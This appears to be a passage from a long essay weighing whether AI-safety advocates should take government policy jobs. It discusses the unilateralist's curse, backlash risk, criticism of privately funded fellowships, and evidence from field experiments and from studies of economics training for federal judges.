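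An official could soften her message without deciding to deceive anyone. In her first memo, she writes "severe risks" because "extinction" would sound strange. Her director changes that to "reliability concerns", and she doesn't object because she has a more important meeting with him next week. After two years, she has excellent access, but none of her colleagues know what she is worried about. Tyre suspected that many people in policy jobs were already understating their beliefs, though he had no specific evidence.

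Some evidence comes from outside government. About ten civil-society organisations, most of which had signed a global call for "red lines" on AI, prepared a joint submission to an international consultation. It named no specific risk, because they feared that officials who disagreed about one would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission that named the risks. Green-Lowe thought this kind of discretion fails because officials who mistake a safety group for an ordinary national security think tank have no reason to call it in an AI emergency, and those who realise it is hiding its focus have no reason to trust it.

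None of this shows how officials behave in private. Restraint can also be sensible, since an official can win money for testing AI models from a minister who cares only about fraud. Bluntness has drawbacks too. PauseAI, an international campaign, withdrew its endorsement of the leadership of Elmore's group, PauseAI US. In a statement reproduced in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, it condemned attacks on people's character. Several commenters replied that actions are good evidence of character and that a movement has to be able to discuss character. Some thought harsh critics make moderate ones look reasonable, an idea called the "radical flank effect". Another commenter had hesitated to join PauseAI in Britain because Elmore's approach seemed to represent it.

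In her 2023 essay, Elmore allowed for work both inside and outside government. She thought outside pressure would give insiders more leverage, as when animal welfare groups negotiate with companies that other activists are protesting against. Her argument is a good reason not to send everyone into government. For an individual official, it matters more whether they will tell their superiors what they believe when a decision depends on it, and whether they could afford to lose the job for doing so.

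### Private money and democratic legitimacy

If a foundation chooses people who share its view of which risks matter most, pays their salaries and helps them into offices that make rules for everyone, it could shape those rules around a view that voters never chose and may not know anyone is promoting. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told Politico that he saw a push to make long-term risk "the only thing we should care about". He feared that limits on who could work on risky AI would favour today's leading companies. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) answered that rules for frontier models would burden companies like OpenAI and Anthropic but not smaller developers.

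Both views could be right about different rules. A million-dollar licence is trivial for a company training a billion-dollar model but ruinous for a university laboratory. If the law exempts the laboratory, as Open Philanthropy intended, the cost falls on companies that can afford it. Much then depends on whether the exemption survives years of lobbying.

Some critics object to the movement's attitude as well as its money. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Alexander McCoy, who sees an "anti-politics" in AI circles, with too little faith in democracy and in ordinary people's understanding of their own interests. A network with this attitude would be a poor judge of how much risk the public wants to accept, however well its members understood the technology.

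The usual defence is that fellows don't vote on bills, that their hosts can ignore them, and that private interests already pay many people to work on Congress. By Green-Lowe's count, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024. But everyone in a meeting knows whom a lobbyist works for. A fellow sits with the staff and drafts for the member, and a visitor may not know who pays her. Publishing the funder, the selection criteria and any ties to AI companies would deal with the secrecy. It would not answer the complaint that money buys one group of citizens more influence than others, which is as true of this organisation as of a great many others in Washington.

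The same critics worry that attention to catastrophic risk crowds out work on present harms such as biased hiring software and invasions of privacy. A committee can hold only so many hearings, and an aide working on engineered pandemics has less time for facial recognition. But Ball thinks that preventing a chatbot from encouraging a teenager's suicide, the subject of the *Raine v. OpenAI* lawsuit, calls for many of the same technical fixes as preventing it from helping to make a bioweapon. Monitoring how people use a model and publishing how it is meant to behave could help with both. These measures would do much less to stop a biased program from rejecting job applicants, so work on bias and privacy would still compete with work on catastrophic risk for staff time.

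### When one official acts alone

Coordination was one of the things that might have changed Tyre's mind about policy work. Without it, a group can do harm even if all its members are careful and want the same thing. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the "unilateralist's curse". It arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on her own judgement to decide whether to take it.

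Imagine that several safety-minded officials all know about a dangerous ability that testers have found in an AI model. Each is wondering whether to leak it to a journalist. The leak has a true value *V\**, which nobody knows. Each official's estimate is *V\** plus a random error, and she leaks if her estimate is above zero. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors and *V\** is negative, the chance that any one official wrongly sees the leak as worthwhile is

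**p = 1 − F(−V\*)**

This *p* is a different quantity from the *p* in the formula for a post. The chance that at least one of *N* officials makes the mistake is

**P = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the leak's true value is −1. A single official then has about a 16% chance of going ahead. The chance that somebody leaks rises quickly with the number who could:

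| Officials who could leak | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

In the model, the problem arises because the most optimistic person decides for everyone, not because anyone is selfish or biased towards leaking. Averaging the estimates would tend to cancel out the errors, but the highest estimate gets further from the truth as the group grows.

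The reverse problem arises when any one person can spoil a good initiative, because the most pessimistic person then decides. In June 2026, safety advocates disagreed about whether the draft Great American AI Act was good enough, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported. No advocacy group can veto a federal bill, but if a wavering sponsor would drop a bill as soon as any respected safety group denounced it, adding more groups would make even a good bill less likely to pass.

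Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can begin by sharing their evidence and reasoning. If they can't, or if they still disagree afterward, each can ask what the initiative would be worth if she were the most optimistic person in the group, because her decision makes a difference only in that case. In one version of the model, the initiative is as likely to be good as bad, and errors in estimating its value are as large as the typical differences in value. Two people should then each act only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54, and four people only if it exceeds 1.

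Most government work doesn't meet the model's conditions. A staffer can't pass a law alone, and the layers of approval that frustrate newcomers also protect against one person's mistake. The curse does apply to actions an official can take without permission, such as leaking a document, describing an attack method to a general or, like Rotblat, telling colleagues about a discovery.

The model also assumes that people's errors are independent, but effective altruists read the same authors and go to the same conferences, so they are likely to share errors. This makes it less likely that one of them will act alone and more likely that they will all make the same mistake. An official who consulted only other effective altruists would then gain false confidence, so she should also ask people who don't share her background. Asking them helps politically too, because officials from one privately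 funded network who agreed on their decisions among themselves would look a lot like the conspiracy that some critics already suspect.

### Working outside government instead

Green-Lowe thinks the people and money would do more in open advocacy. In 2025, he went through the websites and LinkedIn pages of organisations working on AI governance in the United States and counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He thought advocates should outnumber researchers. He argued that governance research mostly helps by making advocates more effective, so a field with few advocates should put more people into advocacy, even if the resulting policies are slightly flawed.

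He tested the objection that researchers also talk to policymakers. If all of them spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as good at it as professionals, the ratio would still be nearly three to one. He did not publish the list behind the count, and he had a stake in the conclusion, since most large AI safety funders had declined to fund his organisation.

The ratio is limited evidence about government jobs because Green-Lowe left government employees out of the count, so it compares two kinds of outsider. It also doesn't measure what one more advocate would achieve. He listed eleven policy ideas that nobody was promoting, but many still needed someone to work out the details and draft the text, which a researcher or a legislative aide could do. His case for advocacy also depends on knowing that the policies are good. He calculated that a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion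 deaths, at a million dollars a life, is worth a trillion dollars, far more than his proposals would cost. By the same calculation, a policy that raised the risk of those deaths by 0.1 percentage points would do a trillion dollars of damage.

Public campaigns can reach people whom officials don't. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* reports a campaign across 12 national groups, a conference at the European Parliament and a London protest with 300 participants. It is not yet clear what these activities changed. The paper argues that a movement must exist before a crisis to turn it into political change, much as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs need a proposal ready. Campaigns also have less control than a fellowship over who acts in their name. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that PauseAI "unequivocally" condemned a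 violent attack by a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on its public Discord server.

Technical research is the other main alternative, and here the choice depends more on the person. *Position* argues that regulators need research before they can put current proposals into effect, and Tyre doubted that they could enforce a safety standard nobody knew how to check. Someone who can invent a reliable test for dangerous behaviour probably shouldn't take a policy job instead, but a lawyer who could never invent one gives up much less by taking it. The term *c* in the formula for a post represents this difference.

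### Adding backlash to the formula

Leaks, secrecy about funding and badly designed rules can all hurt people who had nothing to do with them. The formula needs another term for this:

**net value = p × (d1 − d0) × V − c − b × L**

Here *b* is the added chance of a backlash because this person took the post, and *L* is the loss the backlash would cause. In the starting case the post was worth +1.5. Suppose *L* is 1,000, so that a backlash would destroy as much value as the decisive rule could create:

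| Added chance of backlash (b) | Expected loss (b × L) | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.5 |
| 0.001 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 0.0015 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 2 | −0.5 |

Taking a post is still worthwhile if it raises the chance of a backlash by one in a thousand, but harmful if it raises it by two in a thousand. 80,000 Hours suggested that 200 people should start on this path. If each of them raised the chance by one in a thousand, together they would raise it by about 20 percentage points. At two in a thousand each, the total increase would be about 40 percentage points.

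Higher stakes aren't enough to make the case, because a backlash would probably put the same valuable rules out of reach, so *L* should rise with *V*. If *L* equals *V*, then for the expected benefit to exceed the harm, *b* has to be below *p* × (*d1* − *d0*), which is 0.002 here, even when *c* is negligible.

People who expect superintelligence soon may be tempted to set *L* too low. *The endgame of California's anti AI*, a hostile account of the campaign for SB 1047, accuses its supporters of using dirty tricks, despite the long-term damage to their reputation, because they don't think they have long. The accusation is partisan, but people who expect little time do have less reason to protect their reputation. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues more mildly that a badly timed campaign can harden the opposition, and that when even California rejects a modest bill, politicians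 elsewhere may decide that the case for it was weak. Green-Lowe replies that companies will fight a serious safety bill whenever it appears, so advocates only make existing opposition visible. If he is right, most of the hostility that follows a bill doesn't belong in *b*, which counts only what the entrant adds. California enacted SB 53 a year after the veto of SB 1047, so the first defeat didn't prevent later legislation there.

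A survey experiment could measure part of *b*. Researchers would give congressional staff or voters the same bill and tell a random half that a fellow with EA funding had helped draft it. The difference between the two groups would measure how much knowing about the connection reduces support. Researchers would have to follow a large set of AI bills to learn how often people find out, recording when opponents used the connection and whether any sponsor or vote changed afterwards.

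They would also need similar bills that faced the same industry opposition but had no safety-minded staff behind them. If those did just as badly, *b* is small. Good matches would be hard to find, because safety-minded staff probably choose the more controversial bills. The attacks on EA in 2026 allow a before-and-after comparison, but only of the average effect of people already in government. The next entrant's *b* could be lower, because opponents who already distrust the movement may not need another reason. It could also be higher, if she is the one who leaks.

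## Field experiments on what changes policymakers' decisions

Field experiments can test part of the second premise, that who holds government posts changes what governments do. The main experiments all varied the information or contact policymakers received, and none put a new person into a government job.

### Telling leaders what works

The best evidence that information can change a policy comes from Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with the National Confederation of Municipalities, which trains newly elected mayors at a convention every four years. Brazilian mayors have a lot of power over local policy, so a mayor who changes her mind can usually act on it. In late 2016 the researchers invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors of towns with 5,000 to 100,000 people to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A local instructor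 explained that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, presented results from several randomised trials, and showed the mayors a sample letter.

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came. The researchers compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference to allow for those who stayed away, because the keenest mayors might have both attended and sent reminders anyway. Interviewers who didn't know which group a town was in phoned its officials 15 to 24 months later. In the uninvited group, 31.7% of towns used reminders. Attending the session raised that chance by 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3). So out of every 100 mayors who attended, roughly 32 would have had reminders anyway, 10 had them because of the session, and 58 still had none.

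That standard error gives a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points, so the true effect could be negligible or twice the estimate. The invitation alone had an effect of only about 4 points (10.3 × 0.379). But mayors and tax officials answered separately and gave similar results, and the session had no effect on two policies it didn't promote, financial incentives for taxpayers and electronic procurement. Both findings make it less likely that people were just telling interviewers what they wanted to hear.

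The researchers couldn't observe whether residents paid more tax or tell which part of the session mattered. Some mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters existed, and a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. The information did spread, and more than a year later the tax officials of mayors who attended also had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters worked. Mayors who couldn't run again seemed about as willing to adopt the letters as those who could, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

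### Existing routines

Officials can also take part in a successful test and then drop the idea. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes to their letters and emails. In one trial, a city sent some people its usual letter about an unpaid traffic fine and others a simplified version, then counted how many in each group paid within three months. Across all the trials, the new versions improved the outcome by an average of 1.9 percentage points, from about 15%.

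These cities should have been easy to persuade. DellaVigna and colleagues explain that city staff had helped design each test, and had dealt with most legal and political obstacles before it began. Years later, 14 of 15 staff members who remembered the results recalled them correctly. But the cities went on using the new version in only 27% of cases:

| Feature of the trial | Share of cities' trials that led to adoption |
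|---|---|
| City already sent a similar letter or email | 67% (14 of 21) |
| Letter or email was new | 12% (6 of 52) |
| Positive, statistically significant result | 30% |
| Positive result that could be chance | 25% |
| Negative result | 25% |
| Effect in the largest third | 38% |
| Effect in the smallest third | 17% |
| City's contact for the trial still worked there | 33% |
| Contact had left | 19% |

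Cities adopted versions that had done worse than the old one almost as often as versions that had clearly done better. The size of the effect may have mattered somewhat, but the difference in adoption between the top and bottom thirds was not statistically significant. Whether the city had been sending something similar before the trial mattered most. After the researchers adjusted for other features of the trials, this made a difference of 60 percentage points in the adoption rate, with a standard error of 15. Academics and behavioural specialists had predicted a difference of 11 points.

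The likely reason is that a city's existing notices, such as those for unpaid fines, keep going out after someone changes the wording. A new letter needs someone to decide to send it again, find the staff and keep doing it. When cities failed to adopt a new letter, they usually sent nothing. When asked what would help most, city employees tended to choose having their leaders make adoption a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful options. The cities kept about a third of the improvement they would have gained by adopting everything that worked.

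The cities didn't decide at random which letters would be new, so this comparison is weaker than the trials. They may already have been sending letters about the matters they cared about most. Differences in city resources or postage are a poor explanation, because the gap was just as large between departments of the same city and also appeared for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, but this doesn't rule out differences in priorities. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data, they again estimated a larger effect in towns that already sent some kind of reminder, though they note that a different model could also explain that pattern.

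For someone in an AI policy job, this suggests starting with existing procedures. If an agency already makes AI developers file a yearly security form, an official could add a question about stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) just by changing the form. To create a new inspection programme, she would have to find money, staff and a director who will defend it after she leaves. The adoption rates for contacts who stayed and left also give a reason to doubt one-year fellowships, although the sample is small and cities that keep their staff may be better run in other ways.

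### Access and wording in Congress

Mayors can adopt a policy themselves, but a congressional staffer has to get one past many other people. *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) tested whether contact with researchers affects the early steps of that process. The trial covered 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers, and dealt only with policy on children and families.

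The treatment was the Research-to-Policy Collaboration programme. A staff member asked each office about its goals and what evidence it needed, then matched it with a small team of researchers and arranged a meeting. The office could then ask for a fact sheet, a witness for a hearing or comments on a draft bill. The programme trained the researchers in the lobbying rules and did no lobbying itself. Offices in the control group got publicly available research materials. In a pilot before the trial, ten offices made 79 requests for briefs, speakers, analysis and similar help, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*.

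Over the following six months, Crowley and colleagues found that 23.3% more offices in the programme than in the comparison group introduced a child or family bill with research language in it, and 20.8% fewer introduced one without it. The two groups hadn't differed in the six months before the trial. Social Science Space's *Connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (2024) slightly overstates the result. It reports that legislators introduced 23% more bills of this kind, but the paper's figure is for the number of offices that introduced any.

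Crowley and Scott (2023) call the difference statistically significant in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, an article for Issues in Science and Technology. About 65% of all offices introduced at least one bill with research language. If the two groups were equal in size and "23.3%" means percentage points, a rough 95% interval runs from 4 to 43 points. If it means a relative increase, the gap is only about 14 points and could easily be due to chance. The claim of significance therefore fits better with percentage points, but even then the effect could be small or very large.

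The coders counted calls for new research as "research language", along with references to studies and statistics, so a bill that only told a department to study a problem could qualify. Staff in the programme put 7% more value on research as a way to understand an issue (p = 0.04), but no more on using it directly to develop policy (p = 0.77).

Crowley and Scott point to a review of 30 years of federal bills on behavioural health, in which bills that cited scientific evidence were over three times as likely to become law. The citations may not have caused the difference, since a senior committee member with excellent staff probably cites more research and also passes more bills. To learn whether the citations themselves matter, researchers would have to add them to bills at random and follow the bills to a vote.

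Two other experiments in American legislatures also measured early steps. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with an advocacy group that was requesting meetings with congressional offices. Offices were more likely to send the member or a senior aide when the request mentioned that the attendees had donated to campaigns. So money can help someone reach a decision-maker, but the experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed votes. Adam Zelizer (2018) found that briefings made state legislators more likely to cosponsor the bills concerned. Cosponsoring means adding one's name to a bill in support, which takes a legislator little effort and does not commit anyone to giving the bill a hearing. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) reports a later trial by some of Crowley's colleagues, which measured how state legislators used research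 in public discourse, an outcome even further from a law.

Suppose an AI specialist persuades a House office to add a paragraph on testing to a bill and gets five members to cosponsor it. Both would count as successes by the measures in these trials, even if the committee chair never schedules a markup and the bill never affects what AI developers do.

### How officials weigh evidence

Whether advice works also depends on how people combine it with what they already think. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. They asked each person how much a programme would raise school enrolment, showed them some study results, and asked again. The change in belief follows a simple equation:

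**new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)**

If an official expects a gain of 2 points and a study finds 4, a *k* of 0.5 moves her to 3. With a *k* of 0 she ignores the study, and with a *k* of 1 she adopts its result. Someone who follows the rules of probability gives a precise study a higher *k* than an imprecise one, and treats good and bad news alike.

The respondents didn't quite do this. In one version of the analysis, *k* was 0.17 higher (standard error 0.06) when a result was better than they had expected. For a result two points from the old estimate, that is a difference of about a third of a point. When the researchers kept only the answers with a *k* between 0 and 1, the gap in *k* shrank to 0.08 (standard error 0.06), which could be chance. The evidence that people paid too little attention to a study's precision was similarly mixed. Vivalt and Coville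 used a model built on their estimates to calculate that, after six studies, a typical respondent would think a programme about 9% more effective than she should, and would be too sure of it.

In another part of the survey, 308 people divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. People who saw larger estimated benefits from cash transfers gave them 7.1 points more of the money. Those who saw wider confidence intervals gave cash transfers 8.4 points less, so people did take uncertainty into account when they had to choose.

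Only about a fifth of the respondents were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. This is only a limited weakness, because such people often write the briefings that ministers read. The policymakers were more confident in their initial estimates than the researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes. But the study found no significant difference in bias between the professions, which is a reason to doubt that replacing officials with researchers would by itself remove these errors.

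Hjort and colleagues found less bias in a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors. The officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn the result of a study on early childhood programmes. They reacted about equally to good and bad news, and gave larger studies more weight, though probably not as much more as the difference in size justified. About a quarter didn't change their estimate at all. The experiment measured beliefs only minutes after officials saw the evidence, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

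Policymakers also respond to how evidence is presented. Vivalt and Coville's respondents took better account of precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. *Determinants of using children's mental health research in policymaking* describes field experiments in the United States and Britain in which policymakers engaged more with evidence when the data came from the area they served. An adviser who wants a senator to care about AI-enabled fraud should probably bring figures from the senator's state. Local figures on extinction risk are much harder to find, as are past trials of measures to reduce it.

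### Training officials, including in AI

A single briefing is a weak treatment compared with years of working beside an expert. Some trials in Pakistan come closer to those years of work by training officials in a way of thinking. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen worked with the academy that trains the country's deputy ministers, who are senior civil servants rather than elected politicians. The World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* describes how they gave some trainees *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to working out cause and effect from data, and the rest a self-help book. The trainees then had to summarise their book and explain how they would use it. *Training Policy Makers in Econometrics* reports that those given the statistics book were twice as likely to choose a policy supported by a randomised trial.

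The same researchers also tried to change what officials value. In *Altruism in governance*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024) found that training junior deputy ministers in the usefulness of empathy raised their altruism by at least 0.4 standard deviations. Their blood donations doubled, but only when blood banks asked for their exact blood type.

Their work on AI is the closest to this subject. In October 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared, they registered a trial of an "AI for Policy" workshop. *Training Policymakers in AI* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021) describes the design. *AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) reports that senior officials who attended AI workshops became more willing to adopt AI and directed more funding to digitisation. The researchers also randomly assigned some officials to training in AI fairness activism, which reduced both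 their willingness to adopt AI and the funding they directed to digitisation. Citizens rated the officials' work more highly after the AI training, especially on land disputes, and less highly after the fairness training.

This is fairly strong evidence that what officials learn about AI, and from whom, can push their decisions in opposite directions. It is less useful as a guide to regulation, because the officials were deciding whether their own government should use more AI, and we can't infer from a preference for digitisation whether someone would want limits on frontier models. DellaVigna and colleagues list a 2022 version, with 301 deputy ministers, among studies of mostly hypothetical choices, so the later findings on funding matter more than the changes in attitude.

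### Why the trials test easy advice

Researchers who want a good experiment have strong reasons to choose an uncontroversial policy. They need hundreds of officials who could all adopt the same measure within a year or two, which rules out most national legislation. They also need a partner to give them access to these officials, and a confederation of mayors from rival parties is unlikely to help promote a policy that bitterly divides its members. Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they were cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously sensitive, and because good trials had already shown they worked.

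Wording and cosponsorship are also attractive outcomes because they happen often enough to measure. Suppose that 2% of bills become law and a programme of expert advice raises this to 3%. That would be worthwhile, but a trial would need around 3,800 bills in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The offices in the Crowley trial introduced only 405 child and family bills in six months.

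Governments do test bigger policies, but rarely under such controlled conditions. DellaVigna and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Yang of 633 policies, including carbon trading, that China tried out in some regions. China later adopted about 54% of them nationally. The apparent local effects were probably biased, because officials chose the test sites and local politicians put extra effort into making the trials succeed.

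Unlike reminder letters, a licensing system for AI has no body of randomised trials showing that it prevents catastrophes, and experts disagree about what an adviser should recommend. Some AI safety measures would also cost large companies money, and those companies would hire people to argue against them. The mayors heard one presentation and no paid opposition. A briefing that raises support by ten points when unopposed might achieve nothing if a lobbyist visits the next day. It might also matter more if the office would otherwise hear only from the lobbyist. We can't tell from these experiments which is more likely.

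### From briefings to posts

The experiments justify moderate confidence in the second premise, but only for a narrow class of decisions. If an agency already tests AI models, and its director wants better tests and has the budget for them, an official who knows of a better method has a reasonable chance of getting the agency to use it. But if a Senate committee is deciding whether developers should need a licence, and its members have already promised their voters different things, the experiments give almost no reason to expect that a well-informed staffer would change the result.

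The experiments also support briefing officials at least as much as taking government jobs. The session in Brazil took 45 minutes. If the problem is that officials haven't heard of a good idea, a think tank could tell hundreds of them for the cost of placing a few people in government. A job is more useful when somebody has to put the idea into an existing procedure, get it onto a director's list of priorities and still be there two years later. The study of American cities suggests that these tasks often determine whether cities adopt an idea, though it didn't randomly assign staff to them.

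Another problem is that in most of these trials, officials in the comparison group got little or nothing in place of the treatment. The results therefore compare expert help with very little help. They don't measure *d1 − d0*, the difference between an entrant and her likely replacement.

A fellowship programme could use a lottery to measure the effect of a fellow's priorities. If 150 congressional offices each wanted a fellow, the programme could randomly give 50 of them a safety-minded specialist, 50 a specialist with equal technical training who gives no special priority to catastrophic risk, and 50 nobody. The first two groups would both have an expert, so comparing them would isolate the effect of the fellow's priorities. But with 50 offices in each group, and an outcome that half the offices would reach anyway, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it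 was about 28 percentage points or more. The starting case for the formula assumed an improvement of 2 points over the replacement. Detecting a difference that small in the share of offices reaching the outcome would take nearly 10,000 offices in each group, and Congress has only 535 voting members.

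## Statistical studies of staff, lobbyists and trained judges

Congress is too small for that trial, so researchers studying whether individuals matter in government rely on events they didn't arrange, such as a senator retiring, an aide changing offices or a judge getting a place on a course. They then check whether decisions changed at about the same time, or whether lobbyists' clients changed how much they would pay to influence decisions.

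### Comparing people without a lottery

*How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018) cites a finding by McCrain that House members with more experienced staff are more effective lawmakers. This comparison can't show whether the staff deserve the credit or whether experienced people prefer to work for members who already get things done. Staff cuts would make a better test, but LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* explains that they are rare and usually hit a whole chamber at once, which leaves nobody to compare with. It identifies an exception in 1995, when the House abolished its legislative service organisations and the members who had led them lost staff.

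The usual method is called "difference in differences". Suppose Judge Adams takes an economics course in 1980 and Judge Baker takes it in 1984. In 1979, both vote against regulators in 50% of their cases. By 1981, Adams has risen to 65% and Baker, who is still untrained, to 55%. Something moved Baker by 5 points without the course, perhaps a new precedent, and it presumably moved Adams by about as much:

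**effect of the course = (65 − 50) − (55 − 50) = 10 points**

This calculation works only if the two judges would have changed by the same amount without the course. If Adams was already turning against regulators and signed up for that reason, the calculation wrongly counts that change as an effect of the course. Researchers can check whether the judges were moving in parallel before 1980, but not whether they would have continued to do so without the course.

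### The Manne courses for federal judges

Law and economics is the use of economic reasoning to evaluate legal rules. For example, to decide whether a factory owner was careless, a judge who uses it compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of the accident multiplied by the damage it would cause.

In 1976 Henry Manne began teaching this approach to sitting federal judges at his Law and Economics Center, then at the University of Miami. Corporations and pro-business foundations supplied much of the money, and the Center paid for the judges to stay at a beachside hotel. Manne recalled asking eleven major companies for $10,000 each, in letters that emphasised antitrust law. All eleven paid, ten of them within a few weeks. In 1980 the Washington Post pointed out that the programme's 105 corporate donors almost always had a case before some federal judge.

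Early courses for judges lasted three weeks, six days a week, with classes that could start at nine in the morning and end at ten at night. Later courses lasted at least two weeks. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, two of the best-known economists of the time, from opposite political camps. By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended, including many appointed by Democratic presidents.

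In *Ideas Have Consequences* (2024), Ash, Chen and Naidu matched the attendance records to about 200,000 appeals court cases from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from 1992 to 2003. Courts assign most cases to judges at random, so they could compare trained and untrained judges who heard similar cases on the same court. The organisers also admitted judges in the order they applied and had too few places from 1977 until the late 1980s, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck.

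The researchers compared each judge with others who took the course in different years. They left out judges who never attended, because those judges had already been ruling differently and were on different trends. In simplified form, they estimated:

**vote = judge's usual tendency + that court's tendency that year + γ × trained + error**

"Trained" is 0 before the course and 1 after it, so *γ* (gamma) is the effect of attending. The ranges below extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of each estimate. Unless the table says otherwise, the estimates cover the years shortly before and after the course.

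| Outcome | Change after the course | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeals court opinions | +0.36 standard deviations | 0.10 to 0.61 |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | +15.7 points | 2.6 to 28.8 |
| Conservative votes, economic cases | +30.4 points | 4.9 to 55.9 |
| Conservative votes, economic cases, all years | +5.1 points | −8.6 to 18.8 |
| Conservative votes, other cases | +5.9 points | −8.6 to 20.4 |
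| Prison sentence after a conviction | +6.1 points | 0.6 to 11.6 |
| Prison sentence, drug crimes only | +4.7 points | −5.5 to 14.8 |

Ash and colleagues measured language with software that scores how close in meaning an opinion's words are to terms such as "externality" and "transaction costs". The training's effect on judges' language was largest before 1987 and close to zero over the full period. After 1987, other judges were probably learning the same vocabulary at law school or from colleagues.

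The effect on sentencing is the most surprising because the curriculum gave criminal law little attention, which suggests that a course may change decisions its teachers hardly discuss. One possible reason is the economic theory of deterrence, which holds that a severe penalty can make up for a low chance of getting caught. The effect was smaller for drug crimes, where it could have been due to chance. Friedman usually began his lectures by arguing for legalising recreational drugs.

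### How far to trust the numbers

Of these outcomes, the votes against regulators are the closest to AI policy, but there are several reasons to doubt the size of that effect. In the main analysis, judges were already turning against the agencies in the three years before they took the course, and some may have signed up because their views were changing. Under several reasonable adjustments, the earlier trend disappears and the jump after the course remains, but Ash and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out that changing views led judges to sign up. They were less cautious in an earlier draft, quoted by The Intercept (2018), which described a "sharp and sudden" increase.

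The judges' voting rates also leave little room for such a large effect. The paper's appendix puts the average rate of voting against these agencies at 87%. Judges who had yet to attend were about 4 points below colleagues who never went, which suggests they started at around 83%. Adding 15.7 points would mean that trained judges voted against the agencies almost every time. That is hard to believe, so the true effect is probably well below the central estimate.

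Some of the results also depend on how the researchers weight the data. They give each year of a judge's work equal weight, however many cases she heard that year. When they give each case equal weight instead, the effects on language and on votes against regulators no longer hold up, though the effect on prison sentences does.

The 30-point rise in conservative votes is based on only 800 observations, from a hand-coded sample of about 5% of cases. Over all years, the estimate falls to 5 points, with a range that includes zero. Ash and colleagues use this cautious figure to calculate a "persuasion rate", the share of votes the course changed among those that would otherwise have gone the other way. Judges who had yet to attend voted conservatively in 46% of economic cases, so the rate is 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.46), or about 9%. They also use it to calculate that the programme could explain a tenth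 of the appeals courts' shift towards conservative rulings between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s.

Ash and colleagues reported in an earlier abstract that trained judges also favoured laxer antitrust enforcement, which Manne had emphasised to his donors. They dropped this claim from the abstract published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026. The main antitrust sample contained only about 100 cases, and most of the estimates were too noisy to support any conclusion.

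Despite these weaknesses, the study is good evidence that a short course paid for by outsiders can change what powerful officials decide. The effects on judges' language, rulings on regulators and sentencing come from different data and are in the direction the teaching would suggest, though their sizes are much less certain.

### Whether the judges decided better

The study offers little evidence that the training improved the judges' decisions. Later judges tend to cite opinions they find useful, but citations to a judge's opinions did not rise after the course. Trained judges didn't use more statistical language either, and may have used less. They seem to have learned the concepts of economics without its methods for checking whether they fit the facts. Ash and colleagues do cite one favourable result, from Baye and Wright, who found that parties appealed fewer antitrust decisions by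 judges with economics training.

Whether much of the rest is an improvement depends on the reader's politics. In 1993 the Environmental Protection Agency wanted local producers to pay for a new water supply after groundwater became contaminated. Judge E. Grady Jolly, who had taken the course, rejected the plan as "arbitrary and capricious" and objected to the agency's unrestrained discretion over spending. People who thought regulators ignored costs would call that an improvement, though people who relied on the groundwater might not. Jolly might have ruled the same way without the course.

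The course's balance is also disputed. According to an Econlib commentary, neither the lectures nor the admissions were partisan. But George Priest, who taught there regularly, recalled that Manne kept the liberal economists to topics far from their own work, and said that a liberal teaching supply and demand "is hardly dangerous". The lectures stayed within mainstream economics, but the organisers could still influence judges by choosing which parts of it to teach.

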